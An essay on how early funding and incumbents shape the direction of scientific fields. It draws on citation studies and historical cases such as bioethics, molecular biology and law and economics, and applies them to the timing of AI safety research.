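They accepted that the first two are common, but thought the third hard to establish. Anyone who can see that B will be better has a reason to promote it, for example by selling it below cost at first and raising the price later. And if switching to B now would cost more than it gained, keeping A isn't a mistake. They also attacked the QWERTY example. They considered the experiments that seemed to show a large advantage for the rival Dvorak keyboard dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put the advantage at 2 to 6% at most. Puffert replies that they never dealt with David's point about typing schools, and that people rarely have much foresight about new and untested techniques.

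The objection is probably weaker for research than for keyboards. No one owns a research agenda, so no one can recover early losses by charging for it later, although a large funder can support an unpopular agenda for years. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) themselves wrote in *Path Dependence* that less is known about path dependence outside markets. The objection also concerns only whether fields end up with avoidable mistakes, and early members can set a lasting direction without one, through first- or second-degree path dependence. Second-degree path dependence is still bad news for early funders, because it means they can have great influence over a field when they have no reliable way of knowing which direction to choose.

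### Whether established researchers keep newcomers out

The best evidence on the power of individual incumbents comes from what happens to a subfield after a leading scientist dies. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research. They defined narrow subfields around the papers each scientist had led in the five years before death, using an algorithm that groups articles by subject keywords and by the words in titles and abstracts. They compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive. Since such a death usually has little to do with how a subfield is developing, a difference that appears afterwards is probably an effect of the death.

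Papers by the dead scientists' former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Among papers that later ranked in the top 1% by citations, the rise was about 38%. Most of the additional authors had done little or no work in the subfield before. Their papers addressed its central topics but mostly didn't cite the dead scientist, and they drew on newer ideas from other areas. These authors published no more in total than before, so their papers in the subfield replaced work they would otherwise have done elsewhere.

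The dead scientists seldom controlled money or journals directly. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on review panels for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge an eminent scientist. Consistent with this, outsiders' papers rose by about 13% in the subfields of the more cited half of the scientists, but by only 4% in the rest.

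Former co-authors may have done more to control entry. In the subfields of the more cited scientists, outsiders' papers rose by about 14% where fewer of the co-authors had sat on NIH panels, but did not clearly rise where more of them had. These are only correlations, however, and many of the differences between subfields are not statistically significant.

The study shows that prominent people affect who enters a subfield, but that their influence has limits. Five years after a death, the increase in outsiders' papers fully offset the drop in co-authors' papers. If the subfield had locked in to the old approach, one person's absence would have made little difference. These were also established subfields, and the scientists had not necessarily founded them. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping might even help a new field by giving researchers shared assumptions and methods to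 build on.

A field's leading papers can also become entrenched without anyone keeping newcomers out. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each subject every year. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 for a subject publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one publishing 100,000. New papers in larger subjects were also less likely to displace the work they built on. Papers counted as disruptive if later papers tended to cite them without also citing their predecessors, and 49% met this test in subjects of the smaller size, compared with 13% in subjects of the larger.

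Chu and Evans propose that readers who cannot keep up with new papers judge them by their relation to papers they already know, and that when too many new ideas appear at once, none gains wide attention. If so, founders' papers may not last, because the leading papers change rapidly while a field is small, and those at the top when it becomes large are the most likely to stay there. A funder who wants to influence the canon might therefore do better to act just as rapid growth begins than at the founding.

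They also found that how often scholars cited the leading papers depended much more on the field's size at the time of writing than on its size when the scholars entered it. Even veterans cited the leading papers more as their field grew, which counts against the idea that early training fixes researchers' habits for life.

In their supplement, Chu and Evans consider another explanation that may partly account for the correlation with size, which is that a new field may try several approaches, settle on a fruitful one, and then grow because of it. The leading papers would then last because they are good. Chu and Evans found an effect of size beyond that of time, but could not rule this explanation out. Citation rankings also do not capture some changes in what people do. A blog post about the paper, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), makes an exception for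 tools that a small laboratory can check for itself, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR and deep learning, which spread quickly through large fields.

### What it costs to change direction

If established researchers could easily change topics, a late funder could redirect a field just by offering grants. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, tested how researchers respond to such offers. He studied calls for proposals in which the NIH set aside about $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and compared scientists with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

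Myers also estimated the price of a change in direction from which calls scientists chose to enter, given the money on offer and how closely each call matched their earlier work. A scientist would have to expect about $4 million to make a 30% change, which was a common size in the data. His 2018 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a change of one standard deviation took an extra $1 million a year, a fourfold increase in funds. Both estimates imply that even modest changes are expensive. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), scientists' decisions to apply depended far more on how closely a call matched their past work than on the sum available.

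Targeted funding can be a good investment despite its high price. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that the scientists who applied for the targeted grants were more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost. Redirecting people who work mainly with computers may also cost less than redirecting biomedical researchers, who have laboratories to run.

Researchers who change direction may also produce less influential work. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2021, revised 2024) measured how far each paper departed from its authors' previous three years of work by comparing the journals it cited with those they had cited before. Among 26 million papers published from 1970 to 2015, those with the smallest departures had a 7.4% chance of being in the top 5% by citations for their field and year, compared with 2.2%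 for those with the largest. The gap widened over five decades, and it was smaller but still substantial among papers by the same person.

Part of this penalty could come from lost reputation, since scientists who change topic may be unknown to their new audience. But when Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher in the same journal, about 72% of the penalty remained. The penalty was only slightly smaller for early-career researchers. Training young people therefore does not eliminate the penalty for switching, although it avoids drawing established scientists away from work they already do well.

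These results seem to conflict with the finding that outsiders' work in the subfields of dead scientists is highly cited. But those outsiders chose when and where to enter, and may have had unusually good ideas. They also drew on literature from outside the subfield. If they had always used that literature, their move would be small by Hill and colleagues' measure. Newcomers may do better when they apply what they already know to a new problem than when they have to learn a new literature.

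Some newer evidence suggests that AI tools strengthen existing research directions. In January 2026, James Evans and colleagues published a study in Nature of 41 million papers, using a language model to identify those that relied on AI methods such as machine learning. According to FQxI's *Risky Business*, researchers who used these methods published more than three times as many articles as other researchers, but AI tools favoured well-tested areas over new ideas. This might be because researchers in established areas have more data and more reason to use the tools. AI could also make switching fields easier by helping people learn an unfamiliar literature, and comparing users with non-users would not show which effect is larger.

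### Whether early funding is the cause

If the leading agenda in a field's twentieth year is the one its first funder supported, that funding may be why it leads. But the funder may instead have recognised an agenda that would have succeeded anyway, or another funder may have been about to support the same people. The difficulty of switching agendas is compatible with all three explanations, because it keeps researchers on an agenda however they came to work on it.

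A historian with a complete list of who joined which agenda in a single field, and in what order, could not tell from that list whether the early members had steered the field or the agenda had always had that much appeal. In the Pólya urn, early members influence later ones. Suppose instead that someone picks red's appeal at random at the start, with every value between 0 and 100% equally likely, and each newcomer then joins red independently with that probability. The first newcomer now has no influence on the others, yet every possible sequence of choices has exactly the same probability as in the urn. The sequence red, red, blue, for example, has a probability of 1/12 in both processes.

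To tell the two apart, someone has to add a researcher from outside the process and see whether later arrivals follow. Myers comes close, since budget limits partly decided who received the grants, but he tracked only the applicants' own work, which drifted back within five years, and not whether their students or readers took up the new topic. Azoulay and colleagues have a comparably strong design for studying the removal of a leading scientist. Both studies cover mature biomedical research rather than the first funding in a new field. A more direct test would compare new topics that narrowly won their first funding with topics that narrowly lost it, and count the people working on each twenty years later.

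The studies therefore give good evidence that redirecting established scientists is expensive, and reasonable evidence that prominent scientists discourage outsiders from entering their fields. There is a plausible mechanism by which early funding could determine a field's direction, but much less direct evidence that it does.

### When early influence lasts

Early choices are most likely to last when each new researcher makes the existing agenda more useful to the next, as happens when people share datasets, software, standard tests and specialised skills. A change of technology can wipe out these advantages, because knowing the old tools no longer puts anyone ahead. An outside shock can also lead researchers to change direction despite the difficulty of switching. In 2020 the median departure from previous work, on Hill and colleagues' scale, was 0.82 for papers on COVID-19 and 0.60 for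 other papers. Many scientists moved far from their previous work in a single year, although on average their new work suffered the usual penalty for switching.

Where newcomers get their ideas matters more than how many of them there are. If existing members recruit and train everyone, even a fast-growing field can keep its first direction. A large inflow from another discipline weakens that direction. In the urn, the second newcomer's choice made a difference of 25 percentage points to red's expected share. If half of all later newcomers come from outside and divide evenly between the agendas, while the rest copy existing members, the expected difference shrinks to less than four points by the 200th draw. If only a tenth come from outside, it is still about 17 points.

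Clear experimental tests also reduce the influence of early members, because they give newcomers a reason to join the better agenda whatever its size. If half of the newcomers choose by test results and the rest copy existing members, the inferior agenda's expected share roughly halves each time the field quadruples. If only one in ten uses the results, the field has to grow about a thousandfold to halve that share. A bad early choice can therefore last a long time when few people can check the results, or when the problem lies far in the future and there is little to check yet.

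## What happened when funders built other fields

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wanted to know how earlier philanthropists had built young fields. Its researcher Luke Muehlhauser drew candidates from collections of philanthropic case studies, colleagues' suggestions and his own knowledge. He preferred cases that had good written histories and resembled AI risk research as it was in mid-2016. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) describes eight of them. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the others more quickly, limiting himself to less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, and he warns that his impressions of the cases he studied quickly are more likely to be wrong. He read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories for the project.

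He concluded that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and that these methods often work. He also found that fields differ hugely in how much of their growth comes from deliberate field building rather than outside events.

### Bioethics

Until the 1960s, Americans treated doctors as the authorities on medical ethics, but doctors did little with this authority. From 1903 to the 1970s, the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles, and in 1957 it cut them to ten short statements. Ethical questions then arose about heart transplants, kidney dialysis and scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. Most doctors regarded analysing these questions as a distraction from practising medicine.

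Some leading surgeons did not want anyone else to do it either. The notes Open Philanthropy published with the report quote their testimony from 1968, when Senator Walter Mondale proposed a national commission on medicine and ethics. Christiaan Barnard, who had just performed the first human heart transplant, called the idea an insult to American doctors. His teacher Owen Wangensteen could not see how theologians, lawyers or philosophers would help. Congress still created a commission on research with human subjects in 1974.

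By then, foundations had paid for people who could advise it. The Hastings Center opened in 1969 with money from John D. Rockefeller III, another private donor, the Rockefeller Foundation and a federal agency, the National Endowment for the Humanities. Its founders expected to need four or five staff at most. By the end of the 1970s, the centre had 15 staff, a budget of nearly $1 million, summer workshops and the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation gave $1.35 million for a second centre, the Kennedy Institute at Georgetown University, which opened in 1971. Within three years, the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.

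Tom Beauchamp of the Kennedy Institute became the main author of the Belmont Report, the commission's statement of principles for research on human subjects, while he and his colleague James Childress were writing a textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Muehlhauser considers these two of the most influential documents in the field's history. He also thinks that bioethicists had a large and lasting influence on early laws and court decisions because they had done enough work to count as the experts when governments and judges sought expert advice.

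The textbook had so much influence because it had almost no competition. In 1972, 94 of 102 American medical schools answered a survey. None of the 94 required a course in medical ethics, and 15 taught nothing on the subject. Without required courses there was no market for textbooks, so publishers had not produced any. By 1984, 84% of schools required a course in the first two years, and instructors used the textbook that was available. In his history *Before Bioethics* (2013), one of Muehlhauser's main sources, Robert Baker argues that this is how generations of doctors learned to think in terms of autonomy, justice, beneficence and nonmaleficence (doing good and avoiding harm).

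Theologians did not have such a lasting influence on bioethics, although they were prominent in it several years before secular philosophers arrived in large numbers in the mid-1970s. Daniel Callahan, the Hastings Center's first president, recalled a constant struggle to get the philosophers to tolerate theologians at meetings. The government commission also needed language that would persuade a secular public. The ideas that lasted were those in the texts that official bodies and medical schools adopted.

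Government also created some of the demand for bioethics. In 1983, only 4.3% of the larger American hospitals in one survey had an ethics committee. A presidential commission then encouraged hospitals to set them up and published a model law, and by 1985 the figure was 60%. A field builder could hardly have produced this increase with workshops and fellowships, but foundations had helped create a literature for the new committees to read.

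Europe had the same medical technologies, but doctors there kept control of medical ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated with legal authorities over euthanasia without involving bioethicists in any major decision. Britain's National Health Service quietly limited dialysis to younger patients, without troublesome protest from bioethicists. Baker's comparison suggests that American bioethicists gained much of their influence because doctors neglected the subject. It is weaker evidence about the effect of funding, because in the United States doctors neglected the subject and foundations also funded bioethics. Separating the two effects would require a country where foundations spent heavily on bioethics while doctors kept control, or one where doctors neglected the subject and nobody funded an alternative.

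Muehlhauser estimates that the early funders of bioethics spent $10–20 million between the late 1960s and the end of the 1970s. He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without them, but says it is hard to know. Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, in a history he cites, think that bioethics would probably have been "stillborn" without foundations and federal agencies. Several large foundations that supported the Hastings Center stopped making regular grants for bioethics after the 1980s, and the field survived. If their money caused its early growth, a temporary investment produced a lasting increase in the field's size. People still disagree about whether that was good, and critics argue that bioethicists replaced doctors' bedside experience with simplistic principles.

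### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Philanthropists largely kept cryonics and molecular nanotechnology going for decades, but neither field attracted much scientific interest. Cryonics companies preserve people at low temperatures after death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. The practice began in the 1960s, but the companies had preserved only about 250 people by 2015. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal, set out in a 1986 book, for tiny machines that could build almost anything by placing atoms one at a time.

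Muehlhauser noticed that advocates in both fields had sought a popular audience before doing much technical work, and were dismissive of scientists in neighboring fields. Cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living tissue, and chemists resented the attention given to ideas with little evidence. Some also wrongly suspected that the publicity had brought in large sums of money.

According to one cryonicist's history, cryobiologists responded by calling cryonicists frauds, changing their society's bylaws to keep them out, and threatening to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. They also asked California's funeral regulator to investigate. That cryonicist was involved in the quarrel and may be biased.

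Drexler's field suffered in a different way. He had inspired it and drawn attention to it, but lost control of its direction once a much larger funder arrived. In December 2003, a chemistry magazine published letters in which the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley told him that molecular assembly was impossible. Two days later, President George W. Bush signed a law providing $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research. The law reserved none of it for Drexler's programme, and most went to chemistry and materials science. The word "nanotechnology" now usually refers to that work.

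Early investment can therefore stunt a field if it pays for publicity that turns away the scientists the field needs to recruit. It is uncertain how much this happened here because, as Muehlhauser notes, both fields may have grown slowly because their central claims are doubtful. Bioethicists also antagonized a neighboring profession, yet their field prospered. But they could recruit from philosophy, theology and law, and they got their authority from Congress and the courts, while cryonicists had no comparable substitute for cryobiologists.

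### Molecular biology

Warren Weaver, a mathematician, joined the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932 and took charge of its natural sciences division. He believed the tools of physics and chemistry could answer questions in biology, and from 1933 he paid researchers to try. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, he and his staff looked for scientists whose work crossed disciplines and persuaded them to take up biological problems. They gave large grants to the California Institute of Technology and to the universities of Copenhagen and Uppsala. Weaver first called the programme "vital essences", then "experimental biology", and in 1938 "molecular biology", which became the field's lasting name.

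Weaver concentrated his money unusually heavily. Eric Gilliam's *Turning Risk Appetite Into Impact* (2026) reports that about 80% of the division's budget went to the field for roughly two decades. For the first five years, many of the key experiments barely worked or did not happen. In 1948, the physicist Leo Szilard still hesitated to enter the field because it seemed risky. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953. By then government and industry were starting to fund the field on a larger scale, and Weaver was planning the foundation's move into agriculture.

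By 1965, 18 Nobel Prizes had gone to molecular biology. Fifteen of the winners had received Rockefeller money, on average about two decades before the prize. Gilliam takes this as evidence of Weaver's brilliance, and calls him the greatest scientific grant funder of all time. The long interval does show that the foundation was not just funding established successes. But the number would mean more if we knew how many grantees achieved little, and what share of the field the foundation supported. If it had supported four fifths of the people in the field, chosen at random, about 14 of the 18 winners would have been its grantees. CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations* describes the foundation as particularly important in the origins of modern biomedical research, so a large share is plausible.

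Weaver may have sped up a change in biology that was already under way. *How to produce ‘marketable and profitable results for the company’*, a history of the drug interferon, explains that the Rockefeller money was intended to promote a reductionist biology, one that looks for explanations in the smallest parts of living things. The field took that form and attracted physicists such as Max Delbrück. However, physicists' recent success with atoms was itself a reason to try the same approach on cells, and the geneticist H. J. Muller publicly appealed for outside help with problems that geneticists could not solve alone. *“Molecular Biology”—Pleonasm or Denotation for a Discipline of Its Own?* describes the field as having many origins and rejects the idea that anyone planned it as a merger of disciplines.

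Not everyone admires the direction he chose. *Biopower* connects his programme with an ambition to use the life sciences for social control.

The Rockefeller Foundation returned to laboratory biology in 1984, when molecular biology was already a large field. Few molecular biologists worked on rice, and no one had made a DNA map of the plant. The foundation persuaded some reluctant laboratories to work on rice, trained researchers from rice-growing countries and paid for a journal. Scientists had a DNA map by 1988, and more than 700 of them from about 30 countries had taken part by the time the programme ended in 2000. By then, rice had become the standard plant for studying cereal genomes. This suggests that a funder who enters a field late can still be early in a neglected part of it. However, the Rockefeller Archive Center's account began as an exhibit for the foundation's centenary, and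 it does not estimate how far rice research would have come without the programme.

### Economics courses for federal judges

Law and economics uses economic analysis to explain and judge legal rules, for example by asking whether a precaution would have cost more than the harm it was likely to prevent. The law professor Henry Manne did more than almost anyone to spread it. From 1976 to 1998, his centre ran a two-week economics course for federal judges, funded by corporations and by business-friendly and conservative foundations. The centre paid for judges to stay at a beachside hotel with their families. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended the course.

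*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) estimated how the course affected judges' decisions. Judges who never attended were already different from those who did, so the main analysis excluded them. It compared the change in each judge's decisions after the course with changes among colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. The courts assign cases roughly at random, which makes the judges' caseloads comparable. The course admitted people in order of application and had more applicants than places until the late 1980s, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck.

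The data covered about 200,000 appeals from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 onwards.

| Outcome | Change after the course | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economics language in appeal opinions | Up 0.3 standard deviations in the short run | Disappears in the long run |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16 to 17 percentage points | Some judges may already have been moving that way |
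| Conservative votes in economic cases | Up 5 to 30 points, depending on the years included | Only about 5% of cases have this measure |
| Prison given as a sentence | Up 6 points | Data begin 16 years after the first course |
| Length of sentence | Up about 20% | More sensitive to the statistical method |

The results fit what was taught. Conservative voting did not clearly change in cases unrelated to economics, and the effect on prison sentences was weaker for drug crimes, where some of the best-known instructors favoured legalisation. But the estimated effects on agency votes and economics language disappear when courts and years with more cases get more weight. The trend in agency votes before attendance is also a concern, although it disappears under several reasonable changes to the method.

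Ash and colleagues calculate that the course could account for 10% of the rise in conservative voting on the appeals courts between the mid-1970s and early 2000s. They multiply their lowest estimate, 5 points, by the 40% of judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a 20-point rise. Using the 30-point estimate instead would give 12 points, or 60%, so the share is very uncertain.

The study also offers a rare comparison of early and late training within one programme. Before 1987, the course raised judges' use of economics language by about half a standard deviation, clearly more than over the whole period. Ash and colleagues suggest the early effect was larger because later judges already knew the ideas. The effect on votes against agencies was about the same in both periods, so early training may not have changed judges' decisions more than later training did.

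Law professors who adopted economics early also found the work easy. Muehlhauser quotes Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, who remembered articles that went from first idea to acceptance by a major law review in four days. Economists had already developed the methods, and hardly anyone had applied them to law. Early researchers in such a field benefit from having little competition and don't have to invent the tools. The nearsightedness Ord describes matters less there, because people already know from another discipline what the methods can do.

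Manne also trained law professors and paid for economics students to take law degrees. Sixteen of his 33 fellows found academic posts, mostly in law schools. The John M. Olin Foundation then paid for programmes at elite universities. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other law schools felt pressure to follow, and the foundation paid for programmes at eight more between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on law and economics from 1985 to 1989.

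### Changing strategy and arriving late

Law and economics was one part of a wider effort by American conservatives to counter liberal influence in the law. Muehlhauser's account of the rest relies on political scientist Steven Teles's book *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). The effort went badly at first. Donors paid for regional public-interest law firms, even though the most important decisions were now national. The firms depended on local businessmen, who abandoned free-market principles whenever regulation helped their own companies. The firms also mostly reacted to liberal lawsuits and had few proposals.

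In 1980, Michael Horowitz wrote a report for one of the donors, the Scaife Foundation, criticising nearly all of this. He recommended that the movement:

- organise by issue and work mostly from Washington;
- rely less on business;
- compete for students and ideas at universities;
- give up activities that were easy to count but achieved little, such as filing briefs in other people's cases.

The report circulated widely among conservative donors, who withdrew money from the work it criticised. By the 1990s they had moved that money to a second generation of law firms and to groups such as the Federalist Society, a network of conservative law students and lawyers. Two of the new firms, founded in 1989 and 1991, soon had a record of important Supreme Court cases that none of the older firms could match.

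These funders had spent years and millions of dollars on a poor strategy, but the movement was still able to change course. They mostly changed which organisations they paid. Teles found that change came from new organisations, and that the old ones followed much later, if at all. This fits the evidence that redirecting established researchers is expensive. Starting again with new people may be cheaper, provided the old organisations cannot keep the new ones out. The conservative foundations were also few and in contact with one another, so a single report could reach the people who controlled most of the money. Changing direction would be harder in a movement with thousands of small donors.

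Horowitz's advice may deserve only part of the credit. Ronald Reagan was elected in the year of Horowitz's report, and his administration could offer government jobs and judgeships to young conservative lawyers. The new firms could also learn from the old ones' mistakes, so their better record is partly a return on the earlier spending.

Geriatrics, the medical care of old people, is the clearest example in Muehlhauser's report of a funder arriving late to a field. It already had journals, textbooks and professional societies in the early 1980s, when the John A. Hartford Foundation decided to focus on it almost exclusively. But few American doctors practised it compared with the number of people who would soon be old. The foundation paid for research centres, doctoral students, training for teachers and new curricula. It also worked with grantees to get geriatrics questions into medical licensing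 exams, which gave schools a reason to teach the subject.

By 2012, Hartford had made 560 grants worth $451 million. Muehlhauser has little doubt that American geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without Hartford, but finds it hard to judge how efficiently it spent the money. The total is more than twenty times what he thinks the founders of bioethics spent. This difference doesn't measure the relative efficiency of late field building, because training doctors and nurses costs more than training philosophers, and Hartford's spending covered three decades.

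### How much the cases prove

Some of Muehlhauser's candidates came from compilations of philanthropic successes, and he favoured cases with good histories. Historians seldom write about fields that never formed. Suppose that funders try to start 100 fields, that their money makes no difference, and that ten of the fields flourish anyway. If only those ten get histories, every history will describe early funding followed by success. Including cryonics and nanotechnology reduces this bias a little, but both are famous. Fields that disappeared after a couple of workshops probably left nothing for Muehlhauser to read.

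Outside events contributed to most of the successes. Neoliberalism, the movement for free trade, deregulation and limited government, goes back to a meeting of 26 thinkers in 1938. Its supporters spent decades training academics and writers, then won a rapid series of victories after high inflation and unemployment discredited the prevailing economic policies in the 1970s. Muehlhauser suspects that the biggest reason for its success was that its proposals benefited large companies and rich people, who could afford to promote them. The same method may not work for a field that doesn't benefit such wealthy backers.

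American environmentalism did well with much less direction from funders. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Gallup respondents who wanted more government attention to pollution rose from 17% to 53%. Foundations gave seed money to many of the new organisations, but had little to do with most of the roughly 12,000 local events on the first Earth Day. Environmental groups had almost no part in passing the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. They only later realised that its vague wording let them sue federal agencies, and these lawsuits became one of their most important tools.

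Early funding can still be useful when a field depends on outside events, because someone has to be ready when they occur. Bioethicists were available when Congress wanted advice, and neoliberals had a programme when governments wanted a new one. In nanotechnology, the government mainly funded chemists and materials scientists, who had more feasible projects to offer. If early funders are paying for readiness, their return depends heavily on whether an opportunity arrives, and studies of successes include only the cases where one did.

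Only the Manne study has a proper comparison group, but it measures how training changed people who already held office, not whether early funding made a field larger. Baker's comparison with Europe and Teles's comparison of two generations of law firms are useful, but in each, several things differed at once. None of the histories compares a dollar spent on a young field with a dollar spent on the same field later. They give fairly good reason to think that field building can work, but much weaker evidence that it works better early.

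### Conditions that recur

Most of the successful fields that funders supported began by filling a gap in an established profession. American doctors were not teaching ethics, lawyers knew little economics, and biologists had made little use of new instruments from physics. In the last two cases, another discipline had already developed the methods, so newcomers could do clearly valuable work while the field was still small, which gave others a reason to join.

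Institutions with their own money or authority later needed what the new fields produced. Medical schools needed ethics teachers, government and industry wanted molecular biology, and licensing exams gave schools a reason to teach geriatrics. This allowed some of the original funders to leave. The institutions, as well as the founders, then decided which early ideas would last.

The successful funders paid for substantial work by specialists, usually before seeking wide publicity. They also tended to rely on their own judgement of the people they supported. Teles found that conservative donors accepted distant, hard-to-measure goals when they trusted the person in charge. Weaver had few results to show in his early years.

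Most of these investments took one or two decades to produce results. Fifteen years after the Hastings Center opened, 84% of the medical schools surveyed required an ethics course, and Weaver funded molecular biology for twenty years before the discovery of DNA's structure. The Manne courses worked much faster. Judges' decisions changed within a year or two, because the people the courses trained already had the power to decide cases.

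## What is gained and lost by investing later

Most funders in these histories could wait ten or twenty years for results. A funder who starts later gives up some of that time, but knows more about the problem and which methods work on it.

### Why early research can miss its target

Toby Ord's argument for waiting is based on nearsightedness, the difficulty of judging far in advance which work will be useful. His Global Priorities Project essay imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might later find that AI was not the largest risk, that she had chosen the wrong part of the problem, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done her work anyway. Ord blames her for leaving so much to luck when she could have waited, though not for failing to foresee what happened. People who start later may also find the same work easier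 because they have better tools.

He guessed for these reasons that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of its later value. A few moderate doubts can produce a figure that low. Suppose early work has an even chance of meeting each of three conditions: it addresses the right risk, it takes a useful approach to that risk, and others would not have done it anyway. If later tools would also halve the labour, the early work is worth one sixteenth as much as the same effort later. If each of the four factors is three quarters instead of one half, it is worth almost a third as much.

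Nobody can measure these factors well, so the true discount could be much larger or smaller than Ord's. His guess also compares early researchers with later ones who know what to work on, but people in 2026 still disagree about which research will help. He was also writing about a danger he thought lay mostly decades away, and research done five years before anyone needs it should lose much less value.

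### Two lines of research from before large language models

In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out a research agenda that it later called agent foundations. The agenda covers the mathematics of an ideal reasoner, such as how it should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved, or how it should choose when others can predict its choice. AI companies went on to build their most capable systems by training large neural networks rather than designing them as ideal reasoners, and have made little use of the theory in training or testing those systems. In 2024 MIRI stopped supporting its agent foundations team and turned mainly to policy and public communication.

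MIRI's explanation was that alignment research, including its own, was going too slowly to succeed in the time left. The outcome looks like nearsightedness, but it would look the same if the theory was on the right track and needed a few more decades. In that case, the mistake was to put too few people on it too late.

A method from 2017 fared much better. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train AI systems to pursue goals that are hard to write down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they showed people pairs of short video clips of a system's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a second program to predict these judgements and used its predictions as the reward for training the system. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, including the one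 behind ChatGPT, and it became standard across the industry.

The method needed only a system that could learn from rewards and people who could compare its results, so it still worked after a large change in how AI systems worked. Ord's discount may still partly apply, because the method made language models more useful to customers. That gave companies a commercial reason to develop something similar, and they might have done so a little later without any safety researchers.

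Two well-remembered cases are not enough to test Ord's guess. To test it, someone would have to list all the safety research from a period such as 2010 to 2017, including the forgotten papers, and judge how much of it people use today.

### Resources that keep their value

Ord argued that nearsightedness is much less of a problem for money, advocates, political influence and the ability to earn, because people can direct them at whatever turns out to matter. If ten problems look equally important today but only one will prove to be, a specialist trained now for one of them has a 10% chance of being useful. A generalist who is half as good at each problem is certain to be of some use, and so has five times the expected value. Once people know which problem matters, training a specialist is twice as valuable as training a generalist.

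Early research can build general skills even when its results are worth little. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, described such a year for Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. After finishing his degree in 2020, he took three AI safety internships in a row. He calls his theoretical work in the first "kind of useless impact wise". His project at DeepMind was not very important either, but he learned real skills and came to see AI safety as a possible career. He then joined Anthropic, where he had an excellent mentor in Chris Olah and found that interpretability suited him.

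Money can also grow while its owner waits. Ord expected ordinary investments to buy about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Some people have done far better. Investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 per Anthropic share in March 2025, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, and UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* gives the price at the company's stock market listing twenty months later as $83. Someone who kept $1 million of shares for that time instead of selling them to pay for a fellowship ended up with nearly $15 million. But nobody could have counted on this return. The shares rose because AI was advancing quickly, which also left less time to spend the money.

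Reputation is useful for many purposes too, but it is easier to lose. Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud damaged the reputations of effective altruists who had nothing to do with it, and they could not have protected themselves by changing research direction.

### Handing unfinished research to AI systems

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that research that would take people decades is still worth doing, even though powerful AI may arrive first. AI systems that can do alignment research will need direction, and people can direct them better towards ideas that someone has already made reasonably clear. A half-finished theory can form part of the instructions. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The post gives agent foundations as an example of research that could benefit, so MIRI's abandoned programme may still be useful.

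Readers disagreed about whether anyone would take up the work. One thought that the leaders of AI companies would have to approve it, so researchers should first convince those leaders that their agenda was credible. Another replied that no company stays far ahead for long, and that outsiders could pay to use models nearly as good as the best. The response was that companies might stop selling their best models, and that even a 90-day lead would matter a great deal if progress sped up.

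The more basic objection is that people could spend the same hours on existing AI systems or on policy. One commenter agreed that giving an AI system a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still cut the value of such research by about a factor of ten. A flawed theory might also entrench bad ideas. Another commenter doubted that anyone should hand this work to AI at all, because the systems may be untrustworthy, which is the problem the research is meant to solve.

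If the handover works, it changes what people should do first. Commenters suggested putting off projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering cheap, and starting with ways to check whether an approach has succeeded. One commenter drew a comparison with research on ageing, where scientists spend years collecting data on slow processes. A later AI system could analyse those data quickly, but it could not go back and collect them.

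### Steps that money cannot shorten

Ord illustrates serial depth with a skyscraper, whose builders need one storey in place before they start the next. If a research programme has five years of steps that must happen in order, plus 40 researcher-years of work that can be shared out, ten researchers would finish it in nine years, 40 in six, and 400 in just over five. No budget could get it done in four years, because the ordered steps alone take five.

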